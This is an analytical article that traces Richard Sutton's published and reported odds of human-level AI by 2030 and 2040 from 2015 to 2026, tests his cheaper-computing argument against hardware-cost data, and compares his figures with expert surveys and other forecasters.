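# Richard Sutton's probability estimates for human-level AI by 2030 and 2040

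## What Sutton estimated, and how the figures changed from 2015 to 2026

Since 2015 the computer scientist Richard Sutton has put the chance of human-level artificial intelligence at about 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. In July 2026 a Chinese news outlet reported his estimate for 2030 as 10% and his estimate for 2040 as still 50%. Sutton is a professor at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. He and Andrew Barto shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for that work.

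### The 2015 slides

The earliest known source for the figures is Sutton's slide deck *Creating Human-level AI*. In it, he said that no one knows when human-level AI will first arrive, but offered "an educated guess about the probability distribution": a 25% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance that it never happens. He added that the chance within his listeners' expected lifetimes was certainly significant, and that "we should take the possibility into account in our career plans". The next slide charts the falling cost of computing, a trend he has tied the estimate to ever since.

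The deck is undated and hosted on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) links to it under a talk of the same title, which Sutton gave in San Juan on 3 January 2015. He was one of four overview speakers, and he joined a panel on the same question the next day. Galef (2015), in *AI Conference*, a notice on the institute's site dated 11 January, says that most of the speakers had posted their talks.

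The contents fit that date. Sutton wrote that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had had remarkable success "in the last 2-3 years". His chart of progress in computer Go runs to 2014 and projects a machine world champion in 2025. Nobody would have made that projection much after March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best human players. The organisers barred anyone from sharing a speaker's remarks without permission, and the slides survive without an account of what Sutton said while presenting them.

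His three figures are enough to work out how he divided the probability.

| When human-level AI arrives | Sutton's figures | If it arrives at all |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 25% | 28% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 25% | 28% |
| After 2040 | 40% | 44% |
| Never | 10% | – |

The 40% for after 2040 is what remains after subtracting the 50% for arrival by 2040 and the 10% for never. The right-hand column divides each share by 0.9, the probability that human-level AI ever arrives, which gives about 56% by 2040. (Sutton gave that 90% on an earlier slide, as his answer to whether human-level AI will eventually happen.) 2040 is his median, the year by which he gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving, so it would be a mistake to report it as his predicted arrival date. Assuming human-level AI does eventually arrive, the median is about 2038 if the probability is spread evenly over the 2030s. The slides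 give cumulative probabilities only for 2030 and 2040, so the spread within each period is unknown.

### What would count as human-level AI

Sutton defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The definition comes from John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, and Sutton was still quoting it in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. On the slides he added that intelligence is a matter of degree and that it lies in the eyes of the beholder. Both remarks complicate a dated forecast, because something that comes in degrees has no obvious arrival date.

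Sutton's more specific criterion is that human-level AI arrives when people understand the principles of intelligence "well enough to design and create beings as intelligent as ourselves". People must both gain this scientific understanding and use it to build such beings.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is usually defined differently from Sutton's human-level AI. BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* (2025) defines it as AI that matches or surpasses human cognitive abilities across a wide range of tasks. One can test for this by comparing a system's results with people's, regardless of how it was built. An enormous network trained to equal people at every kind of office work would be a strong candidate for AGI under this definition, but if nobody could explain why it worked, it would be a doubtful case under Sutton's.

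Sutton means a fairly abstract kind of understanding, though. His slides contrast design, in which engineers copy how they think human minds work, with "meta-design", in which they choose only general principles and algorithms and let computation and data determine the rest. He thinks meta-design has done better in the long run. So people would have to know how a mind learns, but not everything a particular machine had learned.

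Sutton told BetaKit that he did not think large language models (LLMs) were the direction "that's going to lead to full intelligence". LLMs are neural networks that first learn to predict text and then usually go through further training to make them useful. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he called them an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, but put fluent language at "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". One thing he finds missing is continual learning, which goes on while a system is in use instead of stopping after training. China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025) quotes him telling an audience in Shanghai that "we don't yet have" it. A system could therefore pass a test of capability years before Sutton agreed that the event he was estimating had happened. That event could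 also come first, if researchers worked out the principles and then needed more years to build the machine.

Sutton and the people reporting his estimates have described the event in different ways. *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022), from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), describes it as understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence. This is a higher bar than matching human intelligence, and "or become" would include humans who had enhanced themselves. BetaKit attached the same two probabilities to "human-like intelligence" early in its article and to "something resembling AGI" at the end, though it also noted that Sutton dislikes the term AGI. In 2015 he had called AGI "a sort of outsider AI", a research community whose complaints about the mainstream were largely true but whose own ideas had not been rigorously vetted.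 The most recent reports sometimes describe the event only as understanding intelligence, without mentioning the creation of a machine.

### The statements from 2016 to 2026

Sutton did not always give numbers. The abstract of a February 2016 lecture describes artificial superintelligences as "not imminent", though they "may well occur within our lifetimes" (UBC Computer Science, *The Future of AI*, 2016).

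The first departure from the usual figures is in an account of Sutton's talk at the Fields Institute, a mathematical research centre in Toronto, on 27 October 2016. Synced's *Richard Sutton*, which the AI news site published in 2017, gives 25% by 2030, only 40% by 2040, and 10% for never. The 40% may well be a mistake. The other two figures match the slides, and a note-taker could easily write "40%" beside "2040" or copy the 40% for arrival after that year. Sutton may also have given a lower number that day. The official abstract, the Fields Institute's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Belongs to Search and Learning*, contains no figures, so settling the point would require the seminar's video.

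After the slides, the best evidence is a talk from the summer of 2022 at the University of Alberta, because the odds appear in a direct quotation. According to Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022), Sutton put the chance of an AI "not unlike human beings by 2030" at about one in four, and thought the chances rose dramatically with each later year as computing got cheaper. His figure for 2030 was the same as in Puerto Rico seven years earlier.

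A year later, Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) announced that Sutton would work with Carmack, the programmer behind the games Doom and Quake, at Carmack's company Keen Technologies. Their target was "a genuine AI prototype by 2030", including AGI "signs of life". A research team can sensibly set a target that it thinks has a one-in-four chance, and a prototype with signs of life is also much less than a being as intelligent as a person. Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) reported Sutton's departure from Keen on 14 July 2026. His new company, Oak Lab, plans to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts.

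There is little evidence of Sutton's estimates in 2024. The page for Amii's October 2024 podcast episode, *Rich Sutton’s New Path for AI*, mentions his belief that researchers might soon understand intelligence more fully, but gives no probabilities. DataFunTalk's *Interview with Rich Sutton on Continuous Learning, Reinforcement Learning*, an undated summary of an unnamed podcast, gives probabilities of 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040 for understanding the fundamentals of intelligence. The themes overlap enough that the summary may be of the same episode, but neither page confirms this.

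Sutton spoke at a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. Jin Yezi (金叶子, 2026), a journalist for the financial news outlet Yicai, reports in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* that an audience member asked Sutton what the "ChatGPT moment" would look like for AI that learns from experience. Sutton replied that nobody could answer precisely, then forecast when people will understand intelligence at a deep level. He gave a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, and regretted that the span was so wide.

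Two other reports cover remarks from the same day. *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (Jin, 2026) is an edited interview from a press session that afternoon. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (Hu Hanyan 胡含嫣, 2026), which ScienceNet reposted from the Shanghai outlet The Paper, covers the morning talk.

| Date and occasion | Wording | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2015, San Juan | "25% chance by 2030", "50% chance by 2040", "10% chance never" | Sutton | His own slides |
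| February 2016, Vancouver | Superintelligences "not imminent" but possible within our lifetimes | UBC Computer Science | Lecture abstract, no odds |
| 27 October 2016, Toronto | 25% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 10% never | Synced | Second-hand notes; the 40% may be a slip |
| Summer 2022, Edmonton | "not unlike human beings by 2030 is about one in four" | Amii | Direct quotation; no figure for 2040 |
| September 2023, Keen partnership | A prototype by 2030 with AGI "signs of life" | Amii | Reliable, but a target and not a probability |
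| Undated, perhaps October 2024, podcast | 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040 for understanding intelligence | DataFunTalk | Weak: a summary of an unnamed podcast |
| March 2025, interview | One in four by 2030, 50/50 by 2040 | BetaKit | Good; the reporter's paraphrase |
| 19 July 2026, Shanghai, forum | 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2040 for a deep understanding of intelligence | Jin | One report, in Chinese translation |
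| 19 July 2026, Shanghai, press session | Median of 2040, perhaps 10 years early or 20 years late | Jin | Edited and translated; credited to the industry |
| 19 July 2026, Shanghai, forum | AGI may need 5, 10 or even 20 years | Hu | Reporter's paraphrase, in Chinese |

### How firm the change to 10% is

Jin's report of the forum is the only known source for the 10% figure. Hu's account of the same event does not mention it, and no recording of the exchange is known. Sutton answered in English and Jin's report gives the figure in Chinese, so an interpreter or a reporter may have got it wrong.

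The article adds to the doubt by introducing the numbers as Sutton's 标准预测, which most naturally means his "standard prediction", because that had been 25% for the previous eleven years. But the Chinese can also mean a prediction by a certain standard, namely when people will understand intelligence, and on that reading the phrase gives no reason for doubt. Nor would it be easy to mishear "twenty-five percent" or "one in four" as "ten percent".

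The afternoon interview does not settle the 2030 figure either. It gives a median of 2040 that could be ten years early or twenty years late, so the range is 2030 to 2060. A 10% chance by 2030 fits if Sutton meant that year as an outside possibility, but 25% fits just as well if he meant the range to hold about half of the probability. The Chinese text also attributes the median to estimates in the industry, although Sutton has given the same median since 2015, and an editor may have moved the attribution. At least one other number in the interview is strange. Asked about his goal of a system that runs on 20 watts, Sutton appears to reply that the human brain needs about 60, where the usual figure is about 20. He may have misspoken, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on any single figure from that day's coverage.

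Hu's "5, 10 or even 20 years" comes from a passage about OaK, a design for a learning agent that Sutton was presenting and conceded nobody could yet build. Counted from July 2026, these intervals end in 2031, 2036 and 2046. The shortest ends just after 2030, which suggests that Sutton did not think arrival before then very likely. But this is a loose remark paraphrased by a reporter, and Sutton could also have made it if he believed the chance was 25%.

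The changed description of the event probably does not explain the drop. On Sutton's criterion, people cannot design a being as intelligent as themselves without understanding intelligence, so the understanding must come first or at the same time. Its probability by any date should therefore be at least as high as that of human-level AI, and the change from the machine to the understanding should have raised the figure. The change could explain the drop only if understanding intelligence "at a deep level" requires more than the slides did, and Jin's article does not indicate what Sutton meant by the phrase.

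It is plausible that Sutton really did become less hopeful about the near term, because he said in the interview that he was somewhat disappointed with the past eight years, in which the industry had concentrated on human data and neglected learning from experience. The safest reading is that he still gives 50% by 2040, which both of Jin's articles support, and that he has probably lowered his estimate for 2030 to 10%, though that figure comes from one reporter. Jin's article has no figure for "never", so the 2015 breakdown of the probability can't be repeated for 2026.

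## Checking the argument from cheaper computing

Sutton did not derive his percentages on the 2015 slides. He argued that human-level AI is possible and will very probably come, gave the probabilities, and then showed a chart of the falling cost of computing. Put in order, his reasoning runs as follows:

1. People are biological machines, so science can eventually work out how they function and build something as intelligent.
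2. Economic incentives will lead somebody to do it, unless humanity destroys itself first.
3. The computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every 18 months.
4. Methods that exploit more computing beat methods built on human knowledge.

### Why Sutton thinks it will probably happen

Sutton thought that once engineers understood how people function, they could improve the design. They have materials that evolution never had, can try things much faster than biology, and can make large changes, while evolution has to proceed by small ones.

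Sutton did not think human-level AI was inevitable, because humanity might destroy itself first. Barring that, he thought too much value was at stake, and too many independent actors were involved, for anyone to forbid or control it. His answer was "Very probably, say 90%", which matches the 10% chance he gave of its never happening.

Sutton's 10% chance that human-level AI never arrives has to cover self-destruction, an effective worldwide ban, and the possibility that the problem is too hard for people. If that chance were 30%, and the other probabilities shrank in proportion, his estimates would fall to about 19% by 2030 and 39% by 2040. The 90% chance that it arrives eventually therefore affects the dated estimates, but it can't explain the dates, because "eventually" could mean 2300.

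### Why computing comes into it

Sutton uses the falling cost of computing to narrow his forecast from "eventually" to the next few decades. He calls the 18-month doubling Moore's law, although strictly that law is about the number of transistors on a chip, not the cost of computing.

His slides covered four fields in which researchers had expected human ideas to be the key. In chess, the key turned out to be large-scale search, which IBM's Deep Blue used to beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Go, it was search based on random sampling, from 2006. In language processing, statistical learning from large amounts of data displaced hand-written rules from about 1988. In recognizing objects in images, neural networks trained for a long time on big data sets took over from 2012.

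In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew a general claim from this history: methods that can use more and more computing win in the long run, by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if the computing available to them were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to get better results. Doing so helps for a while, but then progress levels off, and other researchers overtake them by using search or learning on far more powerful computers that have since become available. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because the losing approach is the one researchers favoured.

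The pattern is impressive, but Sutton picked the cases after the fact, and they show which kind of method wins without showing how long it takes. The delays varied a good deal. Computers beat the best Go players about 20 years after they beat the best chess players, and needed a new kind of search to do it. The networks that took over image recognition were, by Sutton's own account, similar to those of the late 1980s, so in that case the basic algorithm existed well before the data and hardware it needed.

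### Moravec's comparison with the brain

Sutton credited his chart to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) plots how many million instructions per second (MIPS) $1,000 bought from 1900 to 1997. This is probably the chart on Sutton's slide. Moravec used the trend to forecast when computers would match the brain.

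Moravec's *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998) estimates the brain's computing power from the retina's. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated its power at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to have that much power in the 2020s. He thought machines with humanlike abilities would make economic sense once their computers cost about $1,000.

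The date depends heavily on the doubling time. Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998) puts personal computers at just over 100 MIPS in 1997, so they needed about a millionfold improvement, or 20 doublings. At one doubling a year, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, that would have taken until 2017. At Sutton's 18 months it would take until 2027, and at two years until 2037.

Moravec later became more cautious. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gave about 2030, and Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, quotes him in 2009 as expecting to need another 20 or 30 years. (That range, 2029 to 2039, is close to Sutton's two dates, but nothing on the slides connects them.)

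His original forecast now looks about right, at least for the chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing and AI, estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. Bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. So $1,000 bought at most about 9 × 10¹³ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, just under Moravec's figure. The comparison is rough because it uses peak speeds and leaves out the rest of the computer, and these chips often cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

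The 10¹⁴ target is much less certain. Moravec's estimate had risen from 10¹² in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the 1980s, and it reached 10¹⁴ only when he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, objects that the retina does a lot more than detect edges and motion, such as anticipating movement and adapting to different lighting. He also found that the brain exceeds the retina by a factor of a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. With those ratios, Moravec's retina figure gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations a second for the whole brain, and newer neural-network models of the retina give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

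After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. Even at Sutton's rate of a factor of ten every five years, going from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ would take 30 years, which is longer than the period from Sutton's talk to 2040.

### The missing premise

The slides contain no formula for deriving the 25% and 50% estimates from computing power. To calculate them that way, Sutton would need an assumption about how long people will take to find the right algorithms once the hardware exists.

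Researchers have disagreed about this for half a century. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, thought the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough and the field was short of theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought AI programs' performance tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware.

Three months after Sutton's talk, Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, worked out what a brain's worth of computing would cost to run. It came to about $3 an hour on Moravec's estimate. She pointed out that if that estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have started. The cost was about $1 trillion an hour on the most demanding estimate she considered, which involved simulating the brain in great detail.

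Sutton is closer to Moravec, but he doesn't think hardware is enough. "You need fancy algorithms", he said in the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, as long as they "will scale with computation". In 2015 he named a technical problem that his own plan depended on, which was how to make an agent learn efficiently while it acts, including about ways of behaving other than its current one. He thought solving it might supply all the general principles needed for human-level AI. *The Bitter Lesson* passes over this kind of difficulty in half a sentence, where researchers get far more computing power and simply find a way to use it well.

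Sutton could reasonably reply that computing helps to produce the software too. As Carlsmith notes, training turns computation and data into programs that nobody would know how to write by hand. Cheaper computing also lets researchers try more ideas. But training still needs a learning algorithm to start from. Sutton's definition of human-level AI also requires people to understand the principles of intelligence, and they might not understand them even after training a very capable system.

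In the 2022 talk that Amii reported, Sutton tied the odds to computing more directly than on the slides, saying that the chances rise each year as computing gets cheaper. The chance of arrival *by* a given year can only rise, so the interesting claim would be that the chance *in* each year rises, if human-level AI has not arrived before. His figures do imply this. If the yearly chance is constant within each period, 25% by 2030 implies about 1.9% a year from 2015, and the step from 25% to 50% implies about 4% a year during the 2030s. The yearly chance roughly doubles, while at his rate computing per dollar grows a hundredfold every decade, so any link he has in mind between the two is loose.

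### How fast computing has become cheaper

If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 18 months from 2015, it doubles ten times by 2030, reaching about 1,000 times the 2015 amount. By 2040 it reaches about 100,000 times that amount.

The rate was reasonable to use in 2015. Two of the earlier studies that Epoch AI lists, Nordhaus (2001) and Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), found that the instructions per second a dollar buys doubled every 1.6 years. Most estimates for graphics chips (GPUs), the main hardware for modern AI, show slower improvement. The most recent long-run study, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), covers chips from NVIDIA, the dominant manufacturer.

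| Source | What it covers | Doubling time of computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton's slide | Computers in general | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI, older study | 470 GPUs, 2006 to 2021 | 2.46 years |
| Epoch AI, older study | 26 of these common in machine learning | 2.07 years |
| Epoch AI, older study | The best value in each month | 2.95 years |
| Epoch AI, newer study | 24 AI chips weighted by spending, 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years |
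| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007 to 2025, 16-bit | 2.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same, 32-bit | 2.5 years |

(The last two doubling times follow from the growth rates in the study, 40.8% and 31.3% a year.)

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of chips. Machine-learning researchers moved to better chips over time, so the figure for the chips they used partly reflects changes in what they bought, as well as better engineering. For that reason, Epoch AI's older study preferred an estimate of about 2.5 years and considered anything below two years implausible.

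The newer study gives more weight to the chips that buyers spent most on, but it covers only three years. Epoch AI found improvement of 6% a year until mid-2024, then a rough doubling each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. The 90% interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which includes Sutton's figure, but a trend that rests on a single change of generation is a weak basis for a forecast to 2040. Adjusting for inflation also makes a small difference. Without that adjustment, Epoch AI's newer doubling time would be about 1.9 years, closer to the 16-bit figure for Nvidia, which is not adjusted.

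AI programs can often work with short, imprecise numbers, and since 2017 Nvidia has built special units into its chips for the 16-bit calculations that neural networks need. The raw speed of its data-centre chips on such calculations doubled every 1.43 years, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. That is close to Sutton's 18 months, but he was talking about what $1,000 buys. Release prices doubled about every five years, so the speed available for $1,000 took longer than 18 months to double.

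All these GPU studies use peak speeds, which a chip reaches only if data arrive quickly enough from memory. The rate at which Nvidia's chips can move data to and from memory, per dollar, improved by less than 8% a year. For programs that spend much of their time waiting for data, even a doubling every two years is too optimistic.

Small differences in the doubling time add up over 25 years:

| Doubling time | Growth from 2015 to 2030 | Growth from 2015 to 2040 | Year of 1,000-fold growth |
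|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years (Sutton) | 1,000-fold | 100,000-fold | 2030 |
| 1.7 years | 450-fold | 27,000-fold | 2032 |
| 2.1 years | 140-fold | 3,800-fold | 2036 |
| 2.5 years | 64-fold | 1,000-fold | 2040 |

If the computing a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years, close to the older figure for machine-learning chips, a dollar in 2040 would buy less than a twentieth of the computing that Sutton's rate implies. If it doubled every 2.5 years, a dollar in 2040 would buy what his rate implies for 2030.

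Sutton was still using the 18-month figure in 2026. He was asked on the Sequoia Capital podcast about his aim of running a trillion-parameter model on 20 watts, and said that ten years of such doublings would cut the power needed a hundredfold, from 2,000 watts to 20. The figure is better supported for energy. On Nvidia's fastest chips, 16-bit calculations per watt doubled every 1.57 years, so a hundredfold gain would take a little over ten years. The argument is again weaker for memory. Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, said in the same conversation that just storing a trillion parameters would probably take more than 20 watts with current technology.

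### Larger budgets

The computing power available to an AI program depends on the price of computing and on how much someone is willing to spend. In his history of the field, Moravec wrote that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because researchers moved from machines costing millions of dollars to ones costing thousands.

The economist Robin Hanson questioned him about this in a 1998 peer commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Hanson asked whether progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one available. If it depended on the typical computer, he said, one could speed up the field by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else.

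In the 2020s, by contrast, budgets have risen. Epoch AI's figures add up to about $3.8 billion of spending on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a 16-fold rise. Computing per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period, so the amount of computing sold per quarter grew about 40-fold, mostly because of higher spending. With constant spending, a doubling of computing per dollar every 18 months would have given less than a fourfold increase. These totals include chips for running models as well as for training them, but the computing demands of large models have grown at a similar pace, doubling every 6 to 10 months in the studies that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite.

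Sutton was therefore probably too optimistic about prices and much too pessimistic about how much computing AI would get. His argument from economic incentives was a better guide here than his chart. Spending can't keep growing this fast for long, though, because another 16-fold rise would take it to nearly $4 trillion a year. Once budgets level off, growth in computing for AI will again depend mainly on cheaper chips, and it may well be slower in the 2030s than it was in the 2020s.

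If Sutton's estimate simply followed the computing available, this boom should have led him to bring his dates forward. In March 2025 he still gave a one-in-four chance of human-level AI by 2030, and he has probably lowered it since. His estimate seems to depend more on his judgement about algorithms than on the trend toward cheaper computing that he usually cites.

### The projection for computer Go

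In his 2015 talk, Sutton projected a computer Go champion for 2025. The best Go programs had improved steadily since they adopted sampling-based search in about 2005, and he extended that trend to get the date. AlphaGo's victory came in March 2016, about 14 months after the talk instead of the projected ten years.

The line's prediction was wrong because the programs it was based on all used the same basic method. DeepMind combined search with deep neural networks and had the program learn by playing against itself. Sutton's slides covered both sampling-based search and the recent success of deep learning, but he could not predict from a line through past results how well the two would work together.

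This single case does not show that his dates for human-level AI are also too late. Go is unusually favourable because the rules are fixed, the winner is clear, and a program can play as many practice games against itself as its developers can pay for. AlphaGo Zero, a later version, trained on about 5 million games. Sutton said in the Sequoia Capital podcast that in Go "we know the model", whereas an agent in the world has to learn how the world works before it can plan. A projection can also turn out too early if no new method appears and the trend in performance flattens out.

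Moravec's hardware forecast was much more accurate over nearly 30 years than the Go projection was over one year. The cost of computing reflects many small improvements across a whole industry, and it has been fairly predictable. The performance of AI programs also depends on when somebody finds a better algorithm, and Sutton has no trend to extend for that part of his estimate.

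## Comparing the estimates with other forecasts

Although the algorithms have no trend to extend, readers can still compare Sutton's estimates with other people's. A fair comparison needs forecasts that cover the same event and year and account in the same way for the possibility that the event never happens, but hardly any two forecasts match on all three.

### How wording and conditions move the answer

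*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some respondents were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

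An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two events should come at about the same time, yet the medians are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had thought of a job likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of jobs that are hard to automate.

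Even for a single event, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. When respondents were asked in what year the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50%, their median answer was 2040, 17 years away. When others were asked for the probability by fixed years, the median reached 50% in 2057, 34 years away. If phrasing alone can move a median by 17 years, a difference of five or ten years between two forecasters means little.

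AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the task and occupation answers and reporting a range instead of a single year. This gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

A survey's conditions affect the comparison in a similar way. If a survey assumes no major disruption, its results exclude the self-destruction that Sutton counted under "never". Those results are better compared with his odds assuming human-level AI does arrive, which are about 28% by 2030 and 56% by 2040.

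### Forecasts from around 2015

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of about 550 people responded. They asked when machines could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming no major disruption to science. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Linear interpolation between the first two gives a 28% chance by 2030, so these figures for 2030 and 2040 are almost identical to Sutton's.

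The median varied by group, though. The largest group, with 72 responses, came from two conferences on artificial general intelligence, and its median was 2040. The median for the 29 respondents from a list of the field's most-cited authors was 2050. Sutton's event is also somewhat harder to achieve than the survey's, since being as intelligent as people requires more than doing most jobs as well as a typical person. The averages leave out respondents who answered "never", which matters little at the 50% mark, where only 4% gave that answer, but 16.5% gave it at the 90% mark.

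Müller and Bostrom warn that people tend to predict AI "in 25 years or so", no matter when they are asked. In January 2015, 2040 was exactly 25 years away, but Sutton has kept that date since, while a forecaster who always predicted 25 years would now say 2051.

They also published votes from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, including one on a question unusually close to Sutton's criterion. It asked when people would understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Of 89 voters, 28% chose 25 years or less (by 2031), 49% chose 50 years or less, and 21% chose never. These figures are shares of voters rather than probabilities, and Sutton's criterion is about understanding the general principles of intelligence, which may not require an account of the brain. Still, the halfway point in the vote was around 2056, well after Sutton's.

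Machine-learning researchers were more cautious than Sutton. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 9 years, and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. When the question was about occupations instead, the forecast reached 50% only after 122 years. The survey deliberately used a stricter definition than the earlier poll, which accounts for some of the delay. The median forecast was 30 years among respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 74 years among those who took it in North America.

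Other forecasters were bolder than Sutton. In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through conversation. Passing would be a narrower achievement than the one Sutton forecast, and it would not require anyone to understand how the machine did it.

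In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave 2028 as his *expected value*, the probability-weighted average of all possible years. It is often reported as his median. His most likely year was 2025, and he put 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036. If the distribution had the log-normal shape he later described, the median was about 2027, though by 2011 he was giving 2028 as his 50% year. In the comments on the post, Carl Shulman objected that such a narrow range needed a good explanation of why equally knowledgeable people disagreed. That objection applies much less to Sutton's estimate, because he left half of the probability for after 2040 or never.

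Sutton's 2015 forecast was typical of people with a particular interest in general AI. It was about ten years earlier than that of the most-cited researchers, about twenty years earlier than that of machine-learning authors as a whole, and roughly a decade later than those of Kurzweil and Legg.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the 2047 result from October 2023 as the most recent from a large expert survey, as of early 2026. Those answers are now three years old. Sandle (2026) covers a newer survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, but the survey's headline finding is about policy rather than dates. More than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

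The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has more recent figures, from April and May 2026. Its panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on forecasting questions. The event they forecast is a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. For the event to count, more than half of the panel must agree that such a system exists.

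The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 on the same assumption. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% in about 2057. Sutton's estimate of 50% by 2040 is optimistic by comparison.

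The panel may well be underestimating how fast AI will progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, while experts did better but still underestimated it. This is evidence about short-term forecasts of capability, so it applies only partly to forecasts of dates decades away.

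Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, asks when the first "general AI system" will be devised. According to a mirror of *When will the first general AI system be devised*, one requirement is a two-hour Turing test with judges who ask difficult questions. The Metaculus median was April 2030 in February 2025. It was April 2033 in a February 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki, and 8 November 2030 by late July. Individual forecasts shifted similarly. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, most of the forecasters it tracks moved their dates later during 2025, and everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

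Sutton's former partner John Carmack gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 in an interview published in early 2023, months before he and Sutton announced their partnership. Sutton's usual figure was less than half that, but the two still agreed on a research programme.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by 2030, and stood by that estimate in Davos in January 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He used AGI to mean a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person.

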